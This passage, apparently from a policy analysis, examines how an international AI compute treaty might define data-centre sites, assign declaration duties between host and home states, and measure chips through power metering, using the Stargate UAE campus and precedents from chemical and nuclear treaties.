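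Companies would have emailed BIS a notification every quarter that included their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Biden's order had called for each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS could have asked where a cluster was but would not have had to, because the topics its questions had to cover were all about models and their safety. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

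President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and no final rule is known to have followed.

| Text | Threshold for a cluster | What makes it one cluster | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place, links above 25 Gbit/s in total, or joint work | "Each Party" |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips | Control by one entity, wherever the chips are | Organisations that own or use the chips |
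| The proposal in the Federal Register | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Links above 300 Gbit/s, direct or through other machines | "Covered U.S. persons" |

### How older treaties draw a site

Draft AI treaties often borrow from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development, took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical and nuclear negotiators both had to decide where one facility ends and the next begins, and they reached different answers.

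The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare civilian chemical plants that someone could misuse. Its verification annex defines three levels of facility, starting with the smallest. A "unit" is the set of vessels and other equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical. A "plant" is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more units. A "plant site" is the "local integration of one or more plants" that are "under one operational control", including common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, warehouses and utilities.

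Whether a treaty adds up production by site or by plant affects what must be declared. For most organic chemicals that the Convention does not list by name, a state must declare any plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year in total, so a company can't avoid declaration by spreading the site's output over several buildings. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the threshold is lower, at 30 tonnes, but it applies to a single chemical at a single plant.

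Chemical parks fit this scheme badly. The companies in a park run their own plants but buy steam, electricity and waste treatment from a common supplier. Industriepark Höchst in Frankfurt belonged to one company, Hoechst, until the late 1990s. The same pipes still connect its buildings, but dozens of firms now share the park and a separate company runs the utilities. The annex has no special rule for parks, so as worded it would have treated Höchst as one plant site under Hoechst and would treat it as many today.

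Suppose three firms in an industrial park each make 150 tonnes of an ordinary organic chemical a year. If one company ran all three plants, the site would produce 450 tonnes and the state would have to declare it. With three separate firms, each is under the 200-tonne threshold and the state need not declare any of them. This is a reading of the text, and practice may differ, because each state's authority collects the figures and has some room to interpret "operational control".

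The chemical definition of a site works best for a company that runs both its reactors and its boilers. But the campus looks a lot like a chemical park, with Khazna presumably in the role of the utilities company. If "operational control" meant control of the computers, each operator would have its own site, and it would be unclear which site included Khazna's chillers. If it meant control of the building, Khazna would have one large site.

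The nuclear definition of a site depends instead on geography and function. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a popular model for AI verification, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of its methods with AI in mind. The agency's most useful text for the campus may be the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access than its ordinary inspection agreements do. The Protocol defines a site as the area that the state marks out in its design information for a nuclear facility, plus all installations "co-located with the facility" for the "provision or use of essential services". The state supplies a map and describes every building on the site, whether or not it contains nuclear material.

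The Protocol's examples of essential services are nuclear ones, such as the treatment of waste, but a data centre's chillers and substations would fit the same idea. The definition doesn't depend on who owns or runs each building. The UAE would draw one line around the halls of every operator and the plant that serves them, then describe everything within it. This definition suits the campus better than the chemical one does. Its weakness is that the UAE could draw the line tightly, leaving inspectors to argue that a building across the road belonged to the site.

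### Four ways to divide 200 megawatts

Suppose the first 200 megawatts consists of four halls, each with 50 megawatts and 25,000 chips. Oracle runs halls 1 and 2, OpenAI runs hall 3, and Core42 leases hall 4. A fast network joins halls 1, 2 and 3, while hall 4 has its own. One cooling plant serves halls 1 and 2, and another serves halls 3 and 4. One fence surrounds all four halls. This layout is invented, but nothing in it would be unusual.

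A treaty could define one site by its fence, its operator, its network or its shared plant. The last column of the table applies the 2024 American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

| Test | Units | Chips in each unit | Chips nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 | 100,000 | None |
| Operator | 3 | 50,000, 25,000 and 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Network | 2 | 75,000 and 25,000 | 25,000 |
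| Shared plant | 2 | 50,000 and 50,000 | None |

A hall of 25,000 chips has about three-quarters of the computing power needed to reach the threshold, so it would not have to be declared if it counted as a separate site. Half of the stage could go undeclared without anyone moving chips or making a false declaration. Harack and colleagues ask how worried inspectors should be about the last fifth of a state's hardware if a perfect system covered the rest, and conclude that there is no short answer. Here the uncovered share would be a quarter or a half, depending on the definition.

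The definition of a site matters much less if the threshold is low. With Scher and colleagues' figure of 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty would cover every hall under any of the four tests, and the choice of test would affect only the number of entries. But there would be many more clusters to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents to be fairly easy to locate, but think that those below 100 may be quite difficult.

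A treaty could define a site by its fence, which inspectors can see and which doesn't move when a lease changes. But a landlord could split a site by building a new fence between two halls, so a treaty would do better to specify a distance between buildings. The larger problem is the Emirati plan to spread the other 4 gigawatts around the country. If the UAE built them as 80 sites of 50 megawatts, each would hold 25,000 chips, and two million chips would fall outside the American threshold.

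**Operator.** Counting chips by operator would help with those scattered sites. If Microsoft ran 20 of the 80, its 500,000 chips would count together, as they would under Baker and colleagues' definition. This test works less well inside the campus fence, where separate companies may be working on one job. It is also easy to manipulate. Unless the treaty counted affiliated companies together, Oracle could put hall 2 under a subsidiary, leaving four units of 25,000 chips and nothing to report.

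**Network.** A large training run needs many chips to exchange data, so this test best fits the purpose of a limit on training. It can count halls as one site even if they belong to different companies or are in different emirates. But the cables are mostly out of sight, and engineers can disconnect a hall or slow a link within hours. An operator facing a limit of 300 gigabits per second could set its link to 290. The treaty would therefore have to count the capacity of the installed equipment, whatever its current setting.

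If Harack and colleagues' assumption about distant data centres is right, even slow links may be enough for training. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this, because their definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", whatever the link speed. Inspectors would still have to show that the chips were working together.

A network test also works poorly for inference, which is answering users' requests, because two halls can each serve millions of people without exchanging much data. Baker and colleagues count such scattered machines as one cluster if one entity controls them, though they admit this is unconventional.

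**Shared plant.** Chillers and substations are large, slow to change and often visible from above. But sharing them shows only that machines are neighbours. In the example, the cooling separates OpenAI's hall from the Oracle halls it works with, and pairs it with Core42's hall, which has its own network. The test also has no natural stopping point, because every data centre on the Emirati grid shares plant with the others. The new gas-fired power station at Al Dhafra could tie together all the sites it supplies. A treaty would have to stop at equipment that serves one location, such as its chillers or its own substation. (Whether common plant would also spoil the meter readings is a separate problem.)

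### Adding linked halls together

A treaty could combine these tests by treating two halls as linked if they meet any one of them, counting all halls connected by a chain of links as one group, and comparing the group's total with the threshold. In the example, the network links OpenAI's hall 3 to Oracle's two halls, and the cooling plant links hall 3 to hall 4. All 100,000 chips therefore form one group, even if the fence is ignored. Together they can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, three times the American threshold.

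Taking hall 4 out of the group would require a different operator and a separate network, cooling plant and location, so a change of lease would no longer be enough.

No known draft combines all four tests, but parts of the idea exist. The American proposal followed links from one machine to the next. Scher and colleagues forbid parties from splitting up or hiding chips to keep a cluster from qualifying, and from rotating small stocks among sites to defeat monitoring. Their ban depends partly on why someone split the chips, and a company can nearly always give a commercial reason for dividing a hall. Adding linked halls together avoids arguments about motive.

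Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for a related problem, in which a government might use some declared chips for undeclared work and also hide a few chips elsewhere, keeping each violation small enough to ignore. They would halve the threshold for each category. Halving would also work in the four-hall example, because each hall's 25,000 chips would then be above the threshold. But a fixed margin fails once someone splits the chips among enough sites. To keep the total for *n* separate sites below the threshold, each site's limit must be the threshold divided by *n*. For 80 sites, the limit would be about 420 GB300 chips each, which would draw less than a megawatt.

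The addition rule can also reach too far. Suppose a university keeps 100 chips in a building cooled by Oracle's plant. The university would become part of a very large group and have to report. A minimum size for each hall would exclude the smallest cases, and some remaining overreach is tolerable if the only consequence is a report. It would be less acceptable if the group's total counted against a limit on computing, because Oracle's machines might then use up the university's allowance.

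The group's total could therefore be used only to decide whether anyone has to report. Each hall would then have its own entry listing its chips, landlord, operator and links to other halls, and each chip would count once towards any limit. The opening stage would appear as four entries under one site. If Core42 gave up its lease, the operator named in the entry for hall 4 would change, but the number of chips and the location would stay the same. This would still leave open which government files the entries.

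This would work less well for the scattered network that Emirati officials are reportedly considering. Halls in different emirates would share no fence or chillers. Only their operators and cables would link them, and those links are hard to establish from outside. Scher and colleagues would bar any party from housing its chips in so many places that monitoring became infeasible, and would let the technical body order a party to merge sites. They favour concentration partly because chips in a few known places are easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. After Iran's attacks, the UAE has good reason to refuse to put its chips where they are easier to disable.

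## Does the duty fall on the host state or on the operator's home state?

Under the rules that already govern chemical plants and nuclear material, the duty to declare the campus would fall almost entirely on the UAE. The state where a private plant is located must declare it, even if foreigners own it. The United States would have to declare only computing that its government owned or that was in a place its government controlled. But negotiators wrote those rules for plants that need workers on site, whereas an engineer in San Francisco can run a data hall in Abu Dhabi.

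### Territory, nationality and control

Only states would be parties to an AI treaty. Oracle, OpenAI and Khazna would report because a government's laws required them to, so the treaty would have to specify which companies and places each government is responsible for. Treaties assign this responsibility on three grounds.

The most common basis for assigning a duty is territory, which makes a state responsible for what happens within its borders, no matter who does it. The second is nationality. A state can make rules for its citizens, and for companies formed under its laws, even when they are abroad. The third is control, which covers places that a state runs outside its borders, such as a military base.

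A treaty that assigns duties by territory would make the UAE responsible for Stargate UAE. Assigning them by the operator's nationality would make the United States responsible, at least if OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster themselves and not through Emirati subsidiaries. Control is harder to apply as a test, because it is unclear what the American government would have to do to control a data hall.

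The word "jurisdiction" adds to the difficulty because lawyers use it for both the power to make rules and the power to enforce them. The United States can make rules for Oracle anywhere in the world. It could order the company's head office to list its chips in Abu Dhabi and fine it for refusing, without any official leaving the country. But American officials could not enter the halls to count the chips unless the UAE let them. Whether Oracle's halls are under American "jurisdiction" therefore depends on which power a treaty's drafters mean.

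### Why a rented hall is not a base

The Chemical Weapons Convention repeatedly refers to places under a state's "jurisdiction or control". The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* describes these as places where a state has "legal or physical control of activities occurring in that place". Places under a state's jurisdiction include its territory, ships and aircraft registered under its flag and, "in certain cases", the territory of another state. Places under its control include occupied territory and its military and government facilities abroad.

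If the UAE lets the American military run part of Al Dhafra Air Base as its own, that part is a place under American control. A hall that Oracle rents from Khazna a few kilometres away would not be. Oracle would hold a private lease, nobody in the hall would be working for the American government, and Emirati police, courts and utilities would have the same authority there as in any other building.

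A lawyer could argue that Washington has "legal control of activities" in Oracle's hall, since it can forbid Oracle to serve a customer or order it to switch the chips off. The commentary's wording leaves some room for this, and it doesn't explain when another state's territory would count. But its examples of control abroad are all occupied territory or places run by a government or its armed forces. The argument is also too broad, because every state regulates its own companies, so every foreign branch of every company would count as a place under its home government's control.

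The Convention's negotiators could not agree on a related question, whether a state "controls" a chemical agent if a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country. They therefore applied "jurisdiction" and "control" to places, because international law is clearer about who controls a place. The earlier Biological Weapons Convention had applied the same words to the objects themselves.

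If Washington took the stake in G42 that some specialists suspect it wants, it would partly own a company operating in another country, which is the case the chemical negotiators failed to settle. A treaty that assigned control by location would largely avoid the question, because Core42's hall would still count as Emirati however large a stake Washington bought.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats industry

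AI data centres are lawful businesses that someone could misuse, so the rules for ordinary chemical plants in the *Chemical Weapons Convention* are a closer model than its rules for weapons. Article VI of the Convention, as published by its inspection body, the OPCW, requires each state to open to verification the relevant chemicals and facilities "located on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". Each state must make an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, make further declarations every year, and give inspectors access.

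Article VI does not mention the nationality of the plant's owner, so Germany declares an American company's factory in Germany. Applied to the campus, the same rule would require the UAE to declare all the halls, whether they belong to Oracle, OpenAI or Core42.

Nationality does appear in Article VII, which sets out the laws states must pass. Each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing on its territory anything the Convention forbids a state to do. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world, but this requirement covers only "natural persons". The United States must therefore make it a crime for an American chemist to make nerve gas in Abu Dhabi, while the Convention does not require it to extend the same law to an American company there.

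Article VII also concerns forbidden acts, so it does not make a state report lawful plants that its citizens or companies run abroad. Under an AI treaty that copied Articles VI and VII, the United States would not have to declare Stargate UAE, although it would have to prosecute an American engineer who broke the treaty's prohibitions there.

Even the purely territorial part of Article VII would reach further for AI than for chemicals. If an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco started a forbidden training run on chips in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have to prohibit what the engineer and the company did, regardless of their nationality, because both acted on American soil. The UAE would have to act against anyone on its soil who took part, because the chips are there. The Convention requires states to cooperate and give each other legal assistance in such cases, but it does not give either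 state's claim priority.

### When two states report the same thing

The Convention's clearest requirement for two states to report the same thing concerns chemical weapons. OPCW's *Article III* requires each state to give the precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory of any chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", or that are in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If one state's weapons are on another's soil, both states must report them.

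The host may give less detail only when a stockpile is in a place it cannot enter or knows little about, such as a foreign military base. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the host may then omit what it cannot find out, as long as it gives its reasons. This applies only if the weapons are in another state's ownership and possession and in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. The other state, if it has joined the Convention, must still declare everything. The same rules apply to factories that made chemical weapons.

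The table applies these rules to computing. The first two rows follow Article VI, for private industry, and the last two follow Article III. The government-owned chips are hypothetical.

| Computing in the UAE | The United States declares | The UAE declares |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips in a Khazna hall | Nothing | Everything |
| Core42's chips in a Khazna hall | Nothing | Everything |
| The American government's chips in a Khazna hall | Everything | Everything |
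| The American government's chips in an American-controlled part of a base | Everything | What it can find out, with reasons for any gaps |

In the fourth case, double counting should be easy to avoid. The host lists the chips separately as another state's, so the inspectorate knows to look for a matching American entry. Double counting is harder to avoid in the third case. The United States must declare the chips because it owns them, and the UAE must also declare them in full because the hall is still an Emirati place. The two inventories might not refer to each other, so an inspectorate could count the chips twice. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring each state to name the owner in its entry and by giving the chips a shared reference number.

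The Convention also covers weapons that one state has abandoned in another. Both states must declare them, and each has a full legal duty to destroy them even if the other fails to act. The state that abandoned the weapons pays and supplies the technical help, while the host only has to cooperate. A similar rule for AI would prevent a data hall from going unreported because Washington and Abu Dhabi each assumed the other had declared it.

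The host is also ultimately responsible for another state's active stockpile. It must make its "fullest efforts" to have the weapons removed within a year, and may ask for help if they are still there. If nobody removes them, the host must destroy them. Under a similar rule for a cap on computing, the UAE would be responsible for an illegal cluster on its territory even if another government owned it.

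### What "Host State" means in the Convention

The drafters of an AI treaty would probably want to borrow the Convention's terms for these roles, but its "Host State" means something narrower than the country where a plant stands. The definitions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limit the term to a state whose territory contains facilities or areas "of another State" that are subject to inspection. An American government laboratory in Abu Dhabi would make the UAE a Host State, but Oracle's hall most likely would not, because it is a company's facility, not a state's.

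The "Inspected State Party" is the state that answers to the inspectors. It is normally the state on whose territory, or in another place under whose control, the inspection happens. If inspectors visit one state's own facility on another's soil, the definition also covers the state that owns the facility. The Inspected State Party would therefore be the UAE for Oracle's hall and the United States for an American base.

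An AI treaty would need to use the words "of another State" carefully. Someone could read a facility "of" the United States as one belonging to an American company, and then argue that the United States was the Inspected State Party for Stargate. Article VI of the Convention makes this reading unlikely for chemical plants because it assigns them to states by location. A treaty that borrowed the Convention's definitions without an equivalent of Article VI would be more open to this reading.

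### The nuclear formula

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The agency's standard agreement for these states is INFCIRC/153, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

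"Control" in this formula applies to activities, wherever they take place. The formula therefore seems better suited to computing than the chemical wording is, since a state might control work in a building without controlling the building. But the state itself must have the control. OpenAI's ability to run a cluster from California would not by itself put the cluster under American government control, though the formula could well cover the work if the American government directed it.

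"Under its jurisdiction" is less clear. The formula lists territory separately, so jurisdiction must cover something more. A supporter of home-state reporting could say that it adds companies of the state's nationality, while an opponent could say that it adds ships, aircraft and similar places. The formula does not specify which, and an AI treaty that borrowed it would invite the same disagreement.

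The IAEA's Additional Protocol comes closest to imposing a home-state duty. Its model text requires each state to declare certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if someone carries it out on the state's behalf. This research involves no nuclear material, so inspectors could not find it by tracking uranium. A state might therefore have to report a laboratory abroad that it had funded.

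This rule would cover only part of the work on the campus. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI for a training run in Abu Dhabi, the United States would declare it. If OpenAI trained a model there with its own money, the United States would probably have nothing to declare, because permission to export chips does not specifically authorise the work later run on them. Similarly, if Abu Dhabi's government commissioned research from OpenAI and the company ran it on computers in Texas, the UAE would have to declare it.

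### Who answers for the plant at Eunice?

Urenco USA enriches uranium at Eunice, New Mexico, using European centrifuges. Its parent, Urenco, grew out of the 1970 Treaty of Almelo between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The British and Dutch states each still own a third of it, and German energy companies own the rest. Enrichment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so the European governments had strong reasons to monitor the plant.

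The three European governments signed an agreement with the United States in Washington on 24 July 1992, and it took effect on 1 February 1995, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*). The agreement, reprinted in the German law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994), provides for Urenco and American companies to set up a joint venture "under United States law". The plant, its nuclear material and the transferred technology may serve only peaceful purposes. The Europeans also kept access to certain secret data that the plant would generate.

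The United States is responsible to the IAEA for the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends the IAEA accounting reports from the facilities it licenses, as NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* explains. In December 2020, Eunice was one of four NRC-licensed plants that reported on their nuclear material under a reporting protocol to the US safeguards agreement, but the IAEA was not inspecting it. The only American facility under IAEA inspection then was a government storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina.

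The NRC itself inspects the Eunice plant. Federal Register's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; URENCO USA Facility Authorizations* (2025) records that NRC staff had inspected the plant and authorised the company to introduce uranium into further groups of centrifuges. The public record shows no sign that the British, German or Dutch governments also file accounts for Eunice with the IAEA.

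In 2011 the same three governments and France made an agreement with the United States that set out a similar division of duties for further enrichment plants that Urenco or Areva, a French company, might build there. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) requires the United States to add these plants to its list of facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards. The European governments recorded their view that the plants should have safeguards equivalent to those at their own commercial enrichment plants, as far as the American agreement with the IAEA allowed, but they did not take on a duty to report the plants themselves. The clause remains untried because Areva never built the plant it had planned in Idaho.

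### How well does Eunice match Abu Dhabi?

Eunice resembles the campus in that a foreign company supplies technology its home governments consider strategic, the plant is in a friendly country, and the home governments have protected their interests in a separate agreement. European ownership did not move the reporting duty to Europe, even though two of the governments were part-owners. The case suggests that the United States could keep strict conditions on American chips through its partnership with the UAE and still leave the declaration to Abu Dhabi.

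Europeans own the operator at Eunice, but it is a company under American law and holds an American licence. Stargate would match it closely if Oracle and OpenAI ran their halls through Emirati subsidiaries. If they used branches of their American companies instead, the operator would be foreign, and the comparison would be less useful.

The American safeguards agreement is also unusually lenient, because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Washington chooses which facilities go on the eligible list, which had almost 300 in 2020, and can remove one when it sees fit. According to eCFR, the online code of American federal regulations, the list excludes facilities of direct national security significance. The IAEA then selects facilities from this list. Selected plants have further duties, such as completing a detailed questionnaire about their design, as Hanks explains in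 *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States*.

The Eunice case therefore shows which government reports, but gives little evidence of how much a reluctant host would reveal. An AI treaty based on the American nuclear model would let the UAE keep military data centres off its list. States without nuclear weapons accept a stricter rule under INFCIRC/153, which covers all their peaceful nuclear material.

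An AI model is also harder to track than uranium. Uranium is heavy and traceable, and inspectors can compare how much enters a plant with how much leaves, but they have no such balance to check for computing. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. An operator could send it from Abu Dhabi to California over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes, with no visible change to the chips in the hall.

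### The case for the operator's home state

A government that can monitor only the computers on its own soil may miss a large training run. Suppose a treaty requires reports of runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level in the American proposal of 2024, and OpenAI splits a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations equally between Abu Dhabi and Texas. Each site performs 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold, so neither host state has to report the run. OpenAI knows the total, and the government that regulates OpenAI can demand it.

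Such a run is realistic if developers can train efficiently across distant data centres, as Harack and colleagues assume. Even without such a run, the home state is better placed to ask how the chips are used, because the staff who design the models, allocate the chips and keep the records are likely to be in the United States. Emirati officials could ask the people who maintain the hall, but those workers might know only that the machines were busy.

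Still, Washington does not yet have most of the information that would give it an advantage, since the 2024 proposal apparently lapsed and G42's monitoring system may not cover chips that Oracle or OpenAI owns. That information is what makes a home-state duty attractive, but Washington would get much of it only through the duty itself.

A cap on computing would strengthen the case for the home state. If each country had an allowance and chips counted toward the allowance of the country where they were located, American companies could use up the American allowance and then put another gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi under the UAE's. China would have good reason to object, because the extra computing would mainly serve an American developer. Counting chips by the operator's nationality would close this loophole, but it would not settle who files the declaration. The UAE could report the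 chips and name an American operator, and they would then count toward the American allowance under the treaty.

Home-state reporting would be politically difficult for the UAE because the United States would be telling other governments what facilities are on Emirati territory, perhaps including the coordinates of sites that Iran has threatened to attack. The UAE would probably want at least the right to review such a declaration before the United States submitted it.

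### The case for the host state

The UAE can find hardware without first knowing whose it is. It has customs records for the chips, connection records from its utilities and legal power over every landlord. It can also require Khazna to report an empty hall, which no home state would have a reason to include because the hall has no operator. The 150 vacant megawatts in the earlier example would then be on the register.

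A campus's location is also more stable than its operator's nationality. If the host state reports, the UAE would still file after a sale of G42 or a lease to Microsoft, and would only have to change a name in its declaration. If the home state reports, the same deals could shift the duty between the UAE and the United States, and each shift would risk the campus being counted twice or left out.

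Under a nationality rule, three governments might have to report parts of a single building if it contained an American operator, an Emirati one and a third country's "digital embassy". With host-state reporting, one government would declare the whole building. If inspectors found an unlisted rack, they would know whose declaration was wrong without first establishing who owned the rack.

As host, the UAE may have little interest in checking the campus closely. A senior Emirati official controls the campus's landlord, and Abu Dhabi's government may become a customer. The UAE could also attract more business by asking few questions, as some countries attract shipowners with lax registries. The American government has a similar conflict, since it wants its companies to lead in AI. Giving either government the whole duty would mean relying on one that could gain from reporting a low figure.

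On present evidence, the host state has the stronger claim to report buildings and chips, and the operator's home state to report large training runs. This is an inference from treaties on other subjects, but there is a precedent for dividing a declaration by subject. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) keeps nuclear accounts for its members, and its version of the Additional Protocol, as published by the IAEA, specifies who supplies each kind of information. Five items come from each state, three from the Community, and two from both.

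## Would shared power and cooling defeat separate declarations?

Shared power and cooling would probably not defeat separate declarations, provided that each operator's computers have their own meters. An American company's data hall and an Emirati one may depend on the same substation and chillers, but the cables that feed their computers split before they reach the halls, and inspectors can measure each branch. No measurement can show whose electricity runs the cooling and other shared equipment, but a treaty that counts computers would not require that information. Shared equipment becomes a problem when someone estimates the number of computers from the site's total electricity use, because a small error about the cooling can then hide thousands of chips.

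### From the grid to the chip

A large site takes high-voltage electricity from the grid. Its substation lowers the voltage and sends the power out along feeders, heavy cables that each supply a building or part of one. Inside each building, transformers lower the voltage again, batteries cover short interruptions, and switchboards divide the supply among the halls.

The partners in Stargate UAE plan to fill those halls with Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Lenovo says its version of the rack has six or eight power shelves that supply 50 volts to a metal bar at the back. The rack's 18 computing trays draw power from that bar, and each contains four AI chips and two ordinary processors.

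If an operator rents a whole hall, a submeter (a meter on one operator's branch of a shared supply) at the hall's switchboard can measure all the electricity its computers use there. Large data centres usually feed each rack by two independent routes in case one fails, so inspectors would have to meter both. A meter upstream of the point where the operators' branches split can measure only their combined use. If two operators have racks in the same hall, the racks themselves would need meters. If two customers share the chips in one rack, as they might under a hosting agreement, electricity meters cannot separate their use.

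Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. By Lenovo's figures, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries off about 90 per cent of a rack's heat, and air carries off the rest. A heat exchanger passes the liquid's heat to the building's water loop, which carries it to chillers or outdoor coolers. Once warm water from several halls mixes in one return pipe, inspectors can measure only the halls' combined heat there.

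| Where inspectors measure | Electricity | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | One operator's, unless customers share the chips | One operator's in the liquid; the air mixes with its neighbours' |
| Hall | One operator's, if it rents the whole hall | One operator's, if the hall has its own branch of pipe |
| Building | All the halls, plus the building's own plant | All the halls on the same loop |
| Site | Everything | A total at best, pieced together from several loops |

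### What is known of the campus's plant

In August 2026 Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, with equipment on their roofs and installation under way inside (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, lists the cooling as "Unknown" in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres. Epoch AI updated the entry on 23 November 2026 but still relied on a satellite image from November 2025. It shows no capacity in operation and expects both buildings to open in December.

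If the rooftop equipment is for cooling, each building may get rid of its own heat, and the two would share less equipment than in the worst case. This is a guess based on one remark. Nobody has published the number of substations, the layout of the feeders and water loops, or where any meter is. It is also unclear whether later buildings would use a central cooling plant.

Khazna's 100-megawatt centre in Ajman, another emirate, is the best available clue to how the Abu Dhabi buildings are laid out, because Epoch AI considers it similar. It has 20 halls with 5 megawatts of IT capacity each and uses liquid cooling, according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*. A hall of that size would hold about 35 GB300 racks, or 2,500 chips. If the Abu Dhabi buildings follow the same pattern, Khazna could rent them out one hall at a time, and inspectors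 could measure each operator's consumption separately with a few dozen submeters.

### The power balance

At any moment, the power entering a site has to equal the power used there:

**site power = sum of the operators' IT loads + common load**

The IT load is the power the computers draw. The common load covers chillers, pumps, lighting and the energy that transformers lose as heat. Engineers compare sites by their power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the total power divided by the IT load. A site with a PUE of 1.18 uses 0.18 megawatts on the common load for each megawatt of computing.

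Two governments could disagree about the size of a site if one counted IT load and the other counted total facility power. Epoch AI treats Stargate UAE's gigawatt as IT load, but its *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the American Stargate sites, gives total facility power. If the gigawatt in Abu Dhabi were the total and the PUE were 1.18, the computers would draw 847 megawatts. The 153-megawatt difference would be enough for about 78,000 GB300 chips.

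A mismatch could also distort the division between operators. Say American companies run 800 megawatts of computers and an Emirati company runs 200, with 180 megawatts of common load. The United States declares the 800. The UAE takes the utility's figure of 1,180 for the site, subtracts the American 800 and declares the remaining 380 as Emirati. The Emirati operator would then appear to have nearly twice as much computing as it has.

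Landlords often have to divide the common load anyway to bill their tenants. They can divide it by the electricity each tenant's computers use, by the capacity each has reserved, or by the heat the cooling system removes from each hall. These methods produce different shares. If the Emirati operator had reserved 200 megawatts but was using only 100, and the common load had fallen to 170, its share of that load would be 19 megawatts by use and 34 by reservation.

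Either rule may be fair for a bill, but treaty declarations would be wrong if each country used a different one. If Washington divided the common load by use and Abu Dhabi by reservation, the two declarations would include 185 megawatts of it when only 170 existed. If they swapped rules, the declarations would omit 15 megawatts. It would be simpler to enter the common load once, under the landlord, and leave it out of each operator's figure for computing.

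### A worked case

In an illustrative cluster with 1,000 megawatts of IT load, American companies run 800 megawatts and an Emirati company runs 200. The cluster's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.18, so the common load is 180 megawatts and the site draws 1,180. Each 72-chip rack draws 140 kilowatts, so the cluster has about 7,100 racks and 514,000 chips, including 103,000 chips in the Emirati halls.

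The figure of 140 kilowatts per rack is reasonably solid. It is an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce, reported by The Times of Israel, and Lenovo gives a design figure of 135 kilowatts for its rack, with peaks of up to 155. Even so, if a submeter read exactly 200 megawatts, the operator might have 107,000 chips at 135 kilowatts per rack or 93,000 at 155. Inspectors who wanted to know the number of chips would do better to count the racks.

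The PUE is much less certain. The 1.18 figure comes from IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release that attributes it to modern desert designs in the UAE and labels it "assumed" in its table. Khazna's chief strategy officer put the company's facilities at around 1.5 in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. The Emirati telecoms company du reports 1.4 to 1.6 at full load, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). New liquid-cooled buildings should do better than older ones, so 1.18 is plausible, but nobody is known to have published a PUE for the campus.

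An operator could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose the meter at the fence reads 1,500 megawatts and the landlord claims a PUE of 1.5, which implies 1,000 megawatts of computing. If the true PUE is 1.18, the site has 1,271 megawatts of computing, and the extra 271 megawatts could run about 139,000 undeclared chips.

Much smaller errors still matter at this scale. With 1,000 megawatts of IT load, an uncertainty of 0.02 in the PUE is 20 megawatts, enough to power about 143 racks, or 10,300 chips. The PUE could easily change by that much with the weather, because chillers work harder in August than in January.

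Measuring the operators separately removes most of the problem. The table shows how uncertain the Emirati operator's load would be under four methods, assuming every meter is accurate to 0.5 per cent.

| What inspectors rely on | Uncertainty | In chips |
|---|---|---|
| An assumed common load, with the PUE uncertain by 0.02 | 20 MW | 10,300 |
| The site meter, with every other load known exactly | 5.9 MW | 3,000 |
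| The site meter, minus metered American and common loads | 7.2 MW | 3,700 |
| A submeter on the Emirati halls | 1 MW | 500 |

Calculating the small Emirati load by subtraction is unreliable because errors in the much larger loads carry over into the result. The submeter avoids this by measuring the Emirati load directly, and it doesn't require anyone to know the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

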